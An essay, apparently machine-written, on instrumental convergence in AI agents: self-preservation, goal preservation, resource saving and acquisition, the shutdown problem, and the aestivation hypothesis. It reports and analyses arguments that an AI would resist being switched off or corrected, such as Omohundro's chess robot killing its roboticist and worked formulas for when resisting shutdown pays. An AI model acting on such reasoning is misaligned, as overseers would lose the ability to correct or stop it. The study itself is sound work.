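# Self-preservation and resource preservation as universal instrumental goals, and whether they can ground shared values

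## Means, ends and the claim that some means serve nearly every end

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve something else. The standard example of an instrumental goal is self-preservation, which means acting so as to stay in existence and in working order. A doctor and a chess-playing machine have different goals, but neither can pursue them after it ceases to exist. Another example is resource preservation, which means using no more energy, matter, time or computation than a goal requires and keeping the rest for later. It does not include acquiring more resources.

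The thesis developed in the theory of artificial intelligence, among writers who wanted to predict how machines would behave when nobody yet knew their goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extends it to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. The thesis also raises the philosophical question of whether means that every agent finds useful could supply a value that every agent shares.

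### How means get their value

An agent is anything that chooses among actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone who wants chocolate puts their car keys in their pocket so they can drive to the supermarket and buy some. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, they take the keys out again, because they wanted the keys only as a means of getting chocolate.

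The arithmetic behind such choices is expected utility: the value of an action's possible outcomes by the agent's own standard, weighted by their probabilities. Write U(o) for the value of an outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a. Then

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and the agent takes the action that scores highest. Yudkowsky's example is a sister with pneumonia. Her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living and without it 0.3, so those are the expected utilities of the two actions, and the agent gives her the penicillin.

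The same calculation works for a machine. Suppose a chess program's utility is the number of games it wins, and it has time for ten games against an opponent it beats half the time. Playing all ten has an expected utility of 5. If it could instead spend two games' worth of time improving its search and then expect to win three quarters of the remaining eight, its expected utility would be 6. The program therefore improves its search, even though its utility function contains no term for self-improvement.

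The expected utility formula has no place for instrumental goals, because it links actions directly to outcomes. Yudkowsky points out that instrumental goals come back only when an agent has to work out P(o | a), the probability of an outcome given an action, by tracing how one event leads to another. If some state B tends to bring about C however one arrives at B, a planner saves effort by aiming for B first and considering C later. An instrumental goal is therefore a planning shortcut that depends entirely on beliefs about what causes what. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, without any change in what they care about. The shortcut can fail when a way of reaching B interferes with C. Getting inside a car usually helps someone reach the supermarket, but it may not if they rip the door off with a steam shovel to get in.

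A useful act does not need a separate urge behind it, though it is easy to imagine one. Nearly everyone on an airliner has bought a ticket, but only because they wanted to be somewhere else and expected a ticket to get them there. They would decline a second ticket because it would not help them do that. A strong chess program likewise looks protective of its pawns, but it gives one away when doing so leads to checkmate.

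### From convergent subgoals to a thesis

Yudkowsky (2001) discussed the idea in about three pages of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design for benevolent AI. He wrote that some subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" (final goals) and will appear even if no designer puts them in. His main example was becoming more effective. He thought a goal-directed system has reason to want the future to contain an effective agent with the same goals. That agent need not be the system itself, and a stranger from the star Aldebaran would do just as well if it had those goals. On this view, the system's own survival is simply an easy way to ensure that one such agent exists.

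He listed self-enhancement, curiosity and some working equivalent of aesthetic perception as convergent subgoals that designers could use. He wanted designers to avoid two others, preserving whatever final goals the system currently has and turning matter, including human bodies, into computing hardware. He held that a subgoal's general convergence is "merely an interesting fact about configuration space" and has no special force in any particular agent. For example, a mind whose final goal is to end itself will not form the subgoal of surviving.

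Omohundro (2007) put resources at the centre of the argument in a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. Anything an agent does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). One can therefore think of a rational agent as a device for converting resources into expected utility, and Omohundro derived four drives from that picture. Efficiency is getting more done with the same resources. Self-preservation follows because most agents' goals will go unmet if they die. Acquisition is getting more resources, and creativity is finding new subgoals that raise utility. The companion paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), lists the same four drives in the same order.

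Omohundro treats avoiding waste as a drive, and he also uses it to explain why we should expect machines to maximise expected utility, and so to be the kind of agent that has drives. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person drives in circles, wasting time and fuel, and ends up no better off by their own standard. Omohundro calls anything of this kind a vulnerability, and he appeals to a theorem that an agent without vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. A system that can improve itself has a reason to remove its vulnerabilities, so it should move towards behaving this way.

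The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds such arguments less convincing. He argues that bets exploiting incoherent beliefs threaten only an agent that expects to meet a clever bookmaker and is willing to bet. Other agents lose little by staying somewhat incoherent, and they avoid the effort of correcting their beliefs. That seems right, and it is also an argument from efficiency, because removing every irrationality uses resources too.

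In another talk, at the Foresight Vision Weekend in November 2007, Omohundro (2007) described the second of the four drives differently, as a drive to avoid losing resources. He included the chess machine's resistance to being switched off under this drive. On this reading, self-preservation is close to a special case of resource preservation, in which the agent itself is what it most needs to keep.

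The better-known statement is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. It defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". It drops creativity from the earlier list and adds several new items. According to the paper, systems will model and improve themselves, clarify their goals, guard those goals and their own measurements of success, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

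Bostrom developed these ideas into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He credits Omohundro with pioneering the subject but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He notes that people do not have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies. His list has five categories, and much of it overlaps with the earlier lists.

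| | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Omohundro, 2007 talk | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | Survival, as a way to keep an agent with the same goals in being | Self-preservation | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Using resources efficiently | No separate entry | Efficiency | Efficient utilisation | Part of technological perfection |
| Getting more resources | Turning matter into computing hardware | Acquisition | Acquisition | Resource acquisition |
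| Keeping one's final goals | Preserving supergoal content | Part of self-preservation | Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity |
| Improving oneself | Self-enhancement | Starting assumption | Self-modelling and self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement |
| Other entries | Curiosity, aesthetic perception | Creativity | Clarifying goals, guarding the measurement of utility | None |

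The lists differ on efficiency in a way that matters for shared values. Omohundro lists the efficient use of resources separately and keeps it in his later regrouping. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes agents trying to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count. Bostrom includes efficiency under technological perfection, which at its simplest means better ways of turning given inputs into valued outputs, with less energy and fewer or cheaper materials. He gives resource acquisition its own heading, where he describes self-replicating probes that would let an agent expand across the reachable universe.

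His purpose probably explains some of this. He wanted to show that an agent with a harmless-sounding goal could come into conflict with human interests, and an agent that merely avoids waste doesn't illustrate that well. Omohundro, too, called acquisition the source of most of the scary scenarios, and he said less about efficiency when he had to be brief. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the ten-minute conference presentation of his paper, Omohundro (2009) mentions efficiency only as one way for a system to improve itself. His one-sentence versions from 2016 include a sentence on acquiring resources but none on saving them, unless the sentence on improving one's algorithms counts.

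A joule of energy is equally useful to an agent whether the agent saved it or captured it, but a captured joule may have belonged to its neighbours. An efficient agent is therefore not necessarily safe, because Omohundro's argument includes no reason for an agent to stop at efficiency when it could also acquire more resources.

### If final goals can be anything

Bostrom pairs the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only about calculating more decimal places of pi.

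Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which makes the thesis more modest than it sounds. It could hold even if there were objective moral facts that motivated anyone who fully understood them, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

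The orthogonality thesis has exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system can't hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easily people could build them. Someone who thinks that skill at planning brings moral insight, and that this insight governs what an agent does, will reject the thesis. On that view, intelligent agents might already share ends.

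For everyone else, the orthogonality thesis makes common means interesting. If final goals can differ without limit, an observer can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goals from its intelligence, and cannot assume that any two agents share an end. But the sand-counter and the calculator of pi both need energy, and both need to survive to continue their work. Bostrom was interested in prediction, since even someone who knows neither what an agent's designers intended nor what it inherited from a human template can guess some of the things it will find useful. But common means may also be all that agents in general share. In 2008 Roko Mijic had already proposed that agents should adopt such means, which he called "universal instrumental values", as final goals.

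### What usefulness does not settle

Between "this is useful to everyone" and "everyone values this" there is a good deal of room, and people who discuss the subject often cross it without noticing. At least three claims are in play:

- The thing is useful for most goals.
- Most agents pursue it.
- All agents value it for its own sake.

Bostrom's formulation moves in a single sentence from what is useful to agents to what they pursue. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) treats this step as needing its own argument. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but warns that the claim may not help much with prediction.

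A means can be useful for nearly every end without everyone pursuing it or valuing it for its own sake. Filing a tax return, for example, helps with almost anything a person might want to do, because it avoids trouble. Most people file, though some who would be better off filing don't, and hardly anyone values filing for its own sake. Human survival is a less clear example because, as Bostrom observes, people do seem to place some final value on staying alive. He adds that an artificial agent need not place any final value on its own survival.

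In the formula for expected utility, a resource's usefulness affects P, the probability of each outcome given an action, while final value is part of U, the utility of each outcome. Learning that energy helps with a million different goals can change an agent's estimate of P, but it adds no term to U. An agent could also have thrift in its utility function from the start. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a goal of using as few resources as possible among the odd cases in which the usual drives fail, since such a goal would limit the agent's growth. Saving as a means and saving as an end can therefore lead to opposite behaviour. A machine that wants paperclips saves wire so that it can make more of them later, while a machine that values saved wire for its own sake might never use it.

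## Why staying in existence helps with most goals

Omohundro explains self-preservation with a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug a robot, but an unplugged chess robot wins no games. A robot that can predict this gives a low score to any future in which someone unplugs it, so it will look for ways to prevent that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and its utility function gives murder no negative weight.

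A system doesn't need to fear death to reason this way. The same reasoning applies to damage that wouldn't destroy it. Omohundro expects such systems to harden themselves physically and to guard against intruders and deception. He also expects them to store their data in several places, because damage is usually local.

### When resisting is worth the cost

Resisting shutdown uses time and resources that the agent could have spent on its goal. Let V(continue) be the amount of the goal that the agent expects to see achieved if it goes on, V(stop) the amount if it stops, and C the cost of resisting, all in the same units. If resistance is sure to work, it pays when

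V(continue) − V(stop) > C

V(stop) covers everything that happens to the goal after the agent is gone, including what other agents do to advance it. Suppose the agent would achieve 100 units of its goal by continuing, and resisting would reduce that by 15.

| | Achieved if the agent continues | Achieved if it stops | Gain from continuing | Cost of resisting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 15 | It resists |
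| Good successor | 100 | 90 | 10 | 15 | It does not resist |
| Better successor | 100 | 120 | −20 | 15 | It prefers to stop |

With no successor, resisting shutdown leaves the agent with 85 units instead of none. With a good successor, the agent gets 90 units by giving way and only 85 by resisting. It would still prefer to continue, other things being equal, and it would resist if doing so used up less than 10 units. With a better successor, the agent would give up as many as 20 units to bring about its own shutdown. The LessWrong Wiki describes a case of this kind, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take over.

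In practice an agent may not trust its successor. Omohundro thinks that even a system with many copies would usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of anyone else's. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the better successor shares its goal, and expects no value from it otherwise. V(stop) then falls from 120 to 84, and the gain from continuing becomes 16. This is slightly more than what the agent gives up by resisting, so it now resists a replacement it would have welcomed.

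Resistance may also fail, and the shutdown may never come. If resisting lowers the probability of shutdown from g to f, the condition becomes

(g − f) × (V(continue) − V(stop)) > C

If an agent had no successor and could reduce its chance of shutdown only from 50% to 40%, it would gain 10 units on average. It would therefore not give up 15 units to do so.

An agent gains much from staying in existence only if its goal concerns the future and its own work affects whether that goal is achieved. Bostrom accordingly states the argument for an agent whose final goal extends some way ahead. A robot that cared only about its current move would lose nothing if someone unplugged it afterwards. Someone whose only wish is for next year's eclipse to take place doesn't need to stay alive either, because they can't affect whether it happens.

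The agent must also have no other value that outweighs the gain. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that survival may serve one of an agent's final goals while damaging another. A robot that wanted both to win at chess and to respect people's wishes would lose something by fighting the roboticist. That loss belongs in C, and if it were 200 units, the robot would let the roboticist unplug it even with no successor. The original chess robot has no such goal, and Omohundro recommends giving machines cooperative goals to counter the drives.

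Thorstad's objection seems right about what agents will do. But survival is still useful to the respectful robot, which gives up many future games of chess when it lets someone unplug it.

### What has to survive

Suppose someone copies the chess robot's program onto a second machine and scraps the first. The program can still play chess. Bostrom argues that software agents can easily switch bodies or duplicate themselves, so preserving a particular body may matter little to them. He considers the preservation of an agent's final goals "even more fundamental than survival" as an instrumental motivation. For some purposes, he would distinguish such agents by their goals rather than by their bodies, memories or abilities.

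How far a copy can replace the original depends on what the copy is doing. If the second chess program sits idle as a backup, losing the first only interrupts play until the second starts. But if both are already playing different opponents, losing one halves the number of games. Omohundro's reasons for copying are that copies protect against loss and may also achieve more together than a single system could.

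Survival is therefore less of a common interest than it first appears. A chess robot would accept being replaced by a better chess player, and a paperclip machine by a better paperclip maker, but neither would accept being replaced by the other.

### Wanting to be switched off

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a general result about agents with a shutdown button that people may press. Pressing the button shuts the agent down at once. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it, and these choices affect only the probability that someone presses it. Under certain conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen when someone presses it.

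Most of the conditions require the agent's preferences to be orderly. Its preference between two options must not depend on what other options are available, and its preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It must prefer a higher chance of the better outcome and be indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It must also take its own later choices into account. Finally, it must not care whether it has tampered with the button, except for the effects of doing so.

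The theorem does not favour survival. It holds both for an agent that tries to press the button because it has a better successor and for one that tries to prevent the press because it has no successor. The theorem connects an agent's preference to its action, but not to how common that preference is. Other mathematical models are attempts to count the agents with each preference.

An agent with no preference either way would not have this reason to interfere. Thornley argues, from another theorem, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome or the other. According to a further theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to control what happens to the button later, and the more patient they are, the greater the losses they will accept. In the example with no successor, an agent that counted future units at a tenth of their value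 would value the gain at only 10, so it would not give up 15 today, but it would also be bad at any long project.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried to train agents to have no preference about how long they last. As Thorstad describes it, their agents played a simple grid game and learned to choose at random among its possible lengths, while collecting coins as well as they could in whatever time the game took. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more. An agent trained in the standard way will often press the button and collect both coins on the grid. The neutral agent sometimes plays the short game and sometimes the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad treats this loss as a drawback of the method, and notes that it grows without limit as the designer puts more coins in the longer game. The example also supports the chess robot argument,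 since an agent that doesn't mind how long it lasts gets less done.

Thorstad instead objects that nobody in the button theorem asks the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something he has found on a walk, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. A request could change the agent's choice in a similar way. Someone who wants the agent off may know of a danger it has missed, so the agent should lower its estimate of what continuing to run will achieve. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also stop being neutral about tampering with the button, which violates one of the theorem's conditions.

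Neither point would persuade the chess robot. It can infer from the request that the roboticist is worried, but the worry is about people, and the robot cares only about chess games. The disagreement therefore depends on whether capable agents would care what people want. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the argument could assume agents largely unconcerned with human preferences, but thinks they need to argue for this assumption.

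### Keeping the goal

If what matters to an agent is that something with its goal keeps working, it has a reason to protect the goal as well as itself. Omohundro's robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it play checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. This applies only to final goals, since an agent's subgoals change with its beliefs.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a paperclip-making machine that is considering whether to switch its goal to preserving ecosystems. Because it has not changed its goal yet, it judges both options by how many paperclips they would produce, and keeping its current goal will usually produce more.

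The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such a capable machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that came to see this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but if every agent that changes its mind turns out to have had a different goal all along, then the claim that agents keep their final goals is partly true by definition and gives little help in predicting which agents will change.

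An agent would also sometimes change its goal because doing so serves the goal it has now. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and can read its code. It orders the machine to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. The successor formula covers this case too, because an agent that changes its goal is handing over to a successor. Here the handover yields about 10¹⁷ more paperclips than refusing.

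Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) state in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. Sometimes an agent benefits more from actually changing its goal than from keeping the old one and acting as though it had changed, because other agents can see the change. Miller and his coauthors therefore expect such changes mainly where an agent cares how others will treat it and the others can at least partly observe its goals. In their example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates any share below $80 will probably get $80, unless it meets another agent like itself.

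A series of changes to an agent's goals can end badly even if each change is an improvement by the goals it had at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance, each agreeing to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their new standard, the extra thumbtacks they could make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maker now opposes paperclips, which it could have prevented by adding a rule, at the first change, against any later change that would harm its original goal.

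The same authors suggest that agents under intense competition might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited mainly to influencing other agents. Agents with different starting points would then share a goal. The paper uses a fictional story and informal game theory to make this argument, and does not prove that the convergence would happen.

Bostrom also gives a reason for an agent to change its goals that doesn't depend on other agents. Storing and processing a utility function takes resources, so if part of it uses a lot of them and is unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete that part.

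### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the standard argument for keeping one's goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. On their account, an agent is irrational about means when it has a goal and fails to take a means that the goal requires. An agent can do everything its goal requires until it drops the goal, and after that it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to it. They conclude that the agent is at no point irrational about means in dropping its goal.

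One of their examples is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She has not failed to get something she wanted, because by Tuesday she did not want it.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan says that keeping a goal usually does make an agent more likely to achieve it. According to Southan, the paper does not predict that agents will drop their goals, and claims only that doing so would not be instrumentally irrational.

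A critic in the same discussion replies with an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic places her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and pressing the button is necessary to get one.

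The paper anticipates this reply and calls it the "delay objection". It answers that depriving oneself of a means one will need later is normally irrational, but not when the means is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after the goal is gone. The critic responds that to be irrational about means is to not take them, even if the agent never reaches a point at which it counts as having failed.

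Other participants traced the dispute to what it means to have a goal. An agent might judge the whole future by the goal it has now, or it might judge each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. If it judges by its present goal, it has a reason to keep that goal. One participant noted that the second kind of agent would also care which goals it has, because it would want to give itself very easy ones straight away so that it would always succeed. Southan replied that the argument isn't about what satisfies an agent most, and that an agent could judge the future by its present goal but treat failures to achieve it as irrelevant once it no longer has that goal.

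The critic's argument is stronger for a standard expected utility maximiser. Such an agent judges outcomes by its present goals, so if it now wants a wall painted, the prospect of an unpainted wall counts against dropping that goal, whatever the agent will want tomorrow. Southan and colleagues have a stronger case against the wider claim that any rational agent must protect its goals, since an agent might have a goal without evaluating the future in this way.

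Their argument also seems to prove too much. An unplugged chess robot no longer has the goal of winning by the time it misses its games. If losing the goal excuses the failure, then a robot that let someone unplug it for no reason would have made no mistake either.

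## Why saving resources helps with most goals

An agent that stays in existence still needs resources to pursue its goals. Suppose the chess robot has limited money and computing time. It can use its computing time more efficiently by rewriting its search algorithm to find better moves each second. It can save some of its money for next year's tournaments. It can also acquire more money by robbing a bank, which Omohundro expects such a robot to do if nothing in its goals counts against it.

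People often confuse efficiency, saving and acquisition because each leaves an agent able to do more, though they affect its stock of resources differently. Efficiency gets more out of the stock but doesn't necessarily leave any of it unused. A robot with a faster search, for example, may play more games on the same electricity. Saving postpones using some of the stock. Acquisition enlarges the stock, so it is not part of resource preservation.

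Becoming more efficient also uses resources. Omohundro points out that an agent spends resources once to discover and install an improvement and then benefits for as long as it operates, so it should improve itself early. By the same reasoning, an agent with little left to do shouldn't bother. If an improvement takes 20 units of energy and cuts later use by a tenth, it saves energy overall only if the agent would otherwise go on to use more than 200 units.

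### Dividing a fixed stock

Omohundro derives the resource balance principle from the efficiency drive. His example is the design of a human body with limited room for a heart and lungs. A bigger heart pumps more blood, and bigger lungs take in more air. If a little extra room would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should shrink the lungs slightly to enlarge the heart. In the best design, a little extra room would do equal good in either place.

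The same calculation works for a computer with 100 units of hardware to divide between memory (a) and processing (b). Let its utility be

3√a + 4√b, with a + b = 100

The square roots give diminishing returns, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The marginal return, which is the utility that one more unit would add, is 3/(2√a) for memory and 4/(2√b) for processing. With an even split these come to about 0.21 and 0.28, so moving one unit from memory to processing gains about 0.07. The agent should keep moving units until

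3/(2√a) = 4/(2√b)

This makes b/a equal to 16/9, so a is 36 and b is 64. Utility is 18 + 32 = 50, compared with about 49.5 for the even split, and both marginal returns are 0.25.

Dividing resources perfectly instead of evenly improves the result by only about 1%. An agent with 98 units divided perfectly would do as well as one with 100 units divided evenly, so it isn't worth using more than about 2 units to work out the exact balance. An efficient agent will therefore accept some waste.

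The rule also depends on diminishing returns. If utility were a² + b², an even split would equalize marginal returns but give the lowest utility, 5,000, while putting everything into either part would give 10,000.

Omohundro applies the principle to what a system should remember. A memory is useful only if it improves later decisions, so a lesson about tigers that might save the system's life should be stored in full. The system can compress, merge or delete less useful memories. A system that will never meet a tiger should store something else. An agent with 100 units of resources and a utility of 4√a + 3√b, where a is memory and b is processing, would give 64 units to memory and 36 to processing. Agents with different goals can follow the same rule and still allocate their resources differently.

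### Spending now or later

Dividing a limited stock of resources between today and tomorrow can be treated like dividing it between the heart and lungs. Suppose an agent has 100 units to use over two periods, and using x units in either period gives a utility of √x. Using everything at once gives a total utility of 10, while using 50 units in each period gives about 14.1, the maximum.

This assumes that the store is safe. If there is a 50% chance of losing all of it before the second period, the agent should maximise

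√x + 0.5 × √(100 − x)

where x is what it uses now. The best plan uses 80 units now and keeps 20, for an expected utility of about 11.2. Sticking to the even split would give 10.6. So the agent still saves something, because the first few units it sets aside would add so little today.

Some other cases follow from the same arithmetic.

| What happens to the store | Best amount to use now | Expected utility |
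|---|---|---|
| It doubles | 33 | 17.3 |
| Nothing | 50 | 14.1 |
| Half of it decays | 67 | 12.2 |
| It has a 50% chance of vanishing | 80 | 11.2 |
| It is certain to vanish | 100 | 10 |

An agent loses the same amount on average whether half its store is certain to decay or it has a 50% chance of losing the whole store, but the 50% chance gives it more reason to spend early. An agent that cares half as much about the second period would also use 80 units now, even if its store were safe.

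Waiting to spend a resource helps most when each unit will do more later. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, calculates when a researcher should delay buying a computer. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on a current machine finishes earliest if the researcher starts at once. A calculation that would take 41.2 months finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year and then buys a faster machine, which completes it in 26 months.

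Companies that train AI models face a similar choice. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* gives the longest worthwhile run as one divided by the rate of improvement. In a later estimate, Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The combined continuous growth rate is about 1.4 a year, so the limit is 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later, with better algorithms and hardware.

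### When saving stops being rational

When a goal has a deadline, resources left over after it are worthless to the agent. If the chess robot cares only about games played this year, it has no reason to enter December with more money than it can spend by New Year's Eve. Decay weakens the reason to save less than a deadline does. It only reduces how much the agent can expect to get back, because food rots, batteries lose charge, and guarding or repairing a store uses up some of what is in it.

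Competition can make saving irrational even when the resource never spoils. Suppose two agents share a pool of 200 units, and neither can protect what it saves from the other. If both hold back, each can use 50 units now and 50 later, for a total payoff of 14.1. But if each expects the other to take whatever remains, both will use 100 now, for a payoff of 10. An agent that could protect its share wouldn't need to use it so quickly. It would still want to claim that share early, so competition can encourage acquisition without discouraging saving.

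The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, found a similar pressure among colonists spreading from star to star. Where nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, only the colonists who keep up the highest sustainable average speed tend to stay near the frontier. Thriftier colonists fall behind, whatever they might have done with their savings. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, notes that in Hanson's model this pressure acts over many generations of colonists making short hops. Colonists who make a few very long journeys might behave differently.

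Omohundro suggests that a weaker system could defend itself with what he calls "energy encryption". It scrambles its usable energy, such as starlight, in a way that only it can reverse. If a stronger system attacks, the weaker one destroys the key, and the attacker gets nothing useful. The stronger system then has a reason to trade instead. The defence works only if the stronger system believes the weaker one would make its own savings unusable.

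Saving resources also stops being useful once an agent has achieved its goal. If a delivery robot has 100 units of charge and needs 30 for its only trip, the other 70 are useful only as insurance against a detour. Beyond that, it has no reason to waste or protect them. An agent that can never be quite sure it has succeeded may keep finding uses for a reserve, but each additional unit will usually help less.

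### Waiting for the universe to cool

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) describe the largest proposed case of saving resources in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They suggest that advanced alien civilisations may exist but be aestivating (the summer equivalent of hibernating) until the universe is cold enough for the same energy to allow much more computation. This would answer the Fermi question of why we see no sign of them. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the assumption that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. They use information processing and storage to measure how much value a civilisation could create, whether it wants happy minds or knowledge.

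The physics begins with Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, measured from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) puts the limit at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature, and 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 K. A joule is therefore enough for about thirty times as many erasures at 10 K. According to *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), an average digital computer uses millions of times more energy than this limit, so its owner would gain far more from better engineering than from colder surroundings.

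A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards to clear them. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that it must still erase bits to correct errors and to create blank memory. Even a civilisation at the limits of technology would eventually run out of energy, so it would want to use as little as possible for each erasure.

According to the paper, erasing a bit takes the least energy when the waste heat goes into the coldest thing available, which will eventually be the radiation left over from the early universe. That radiation is now at about 2.7 K and cools exponentially as space expands. In about 1.4 × 10¹² years it will reach a floor of about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by faint radiation from the expansion itself. Dividing today's temperature by that floor gives the paper's estimate of a 10³⁰-fold increase in erasures per joule.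 With that increase, the mass of the Earth, converted into energy, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

Unlike the agent with square-root utility, a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible has no diminishing returns, so it has no reason to use its resources evenly over time. On these assumptions it should save nearly everything, and a 10³⁰-fold gain would justify waiting even if it had only a tiny chance of keeping what it saved. The floor on the universe's temperature gives the civilisation a time to stop waiting. If the universe cooled for ever, it might always be better to wait a little longer, and the civilisation would never compute anything.

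In practice the gain would be smaller, because computing warms the computer. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, using one watt, would have a temperature of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K. That is about 10¹⁹ times hotter than the floor, so the gain per joule falls to a factor of about 10¹¹. Spending energy more slowly helps, but a civilisation would have to spend it sixteen times more slowly to double its total number of erasures.

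The ordinary conditions for saving still apply at this scale. The civilisation must coordinate its members so that none uses resources early, and defend its territory while most of the civilisation sleeps. If physics sets a deadline, such as proton decay or a "Big Rip" in which expansion tears everything apart, it must use its resources before then. Impatience may matter less, since a civilisation of software could pause itself and experience no wait. The argument also depends on value coming from computation, because a civilisation that could turn energy directly into something it valued would not care about the temperature.

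Even a civilisation that sleeps to save resources would need to do some work, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach and some stars and gas escape from their galaxies. In *Hidden universal expansion*, one of the hypothesis's originators acknowledges that sleeping civilisations should still have machines gathering intergalactic gas and stopping stars from drifting away. Astronomers have not observed any such activity. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleeping civilisations nearby probably care little about distant matter or about keeping their territory connected. The hypothesis therefore applies to a narrower range of goals than its starting assumption, which covers nearly all of them.

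### What a civilisation would really be saving

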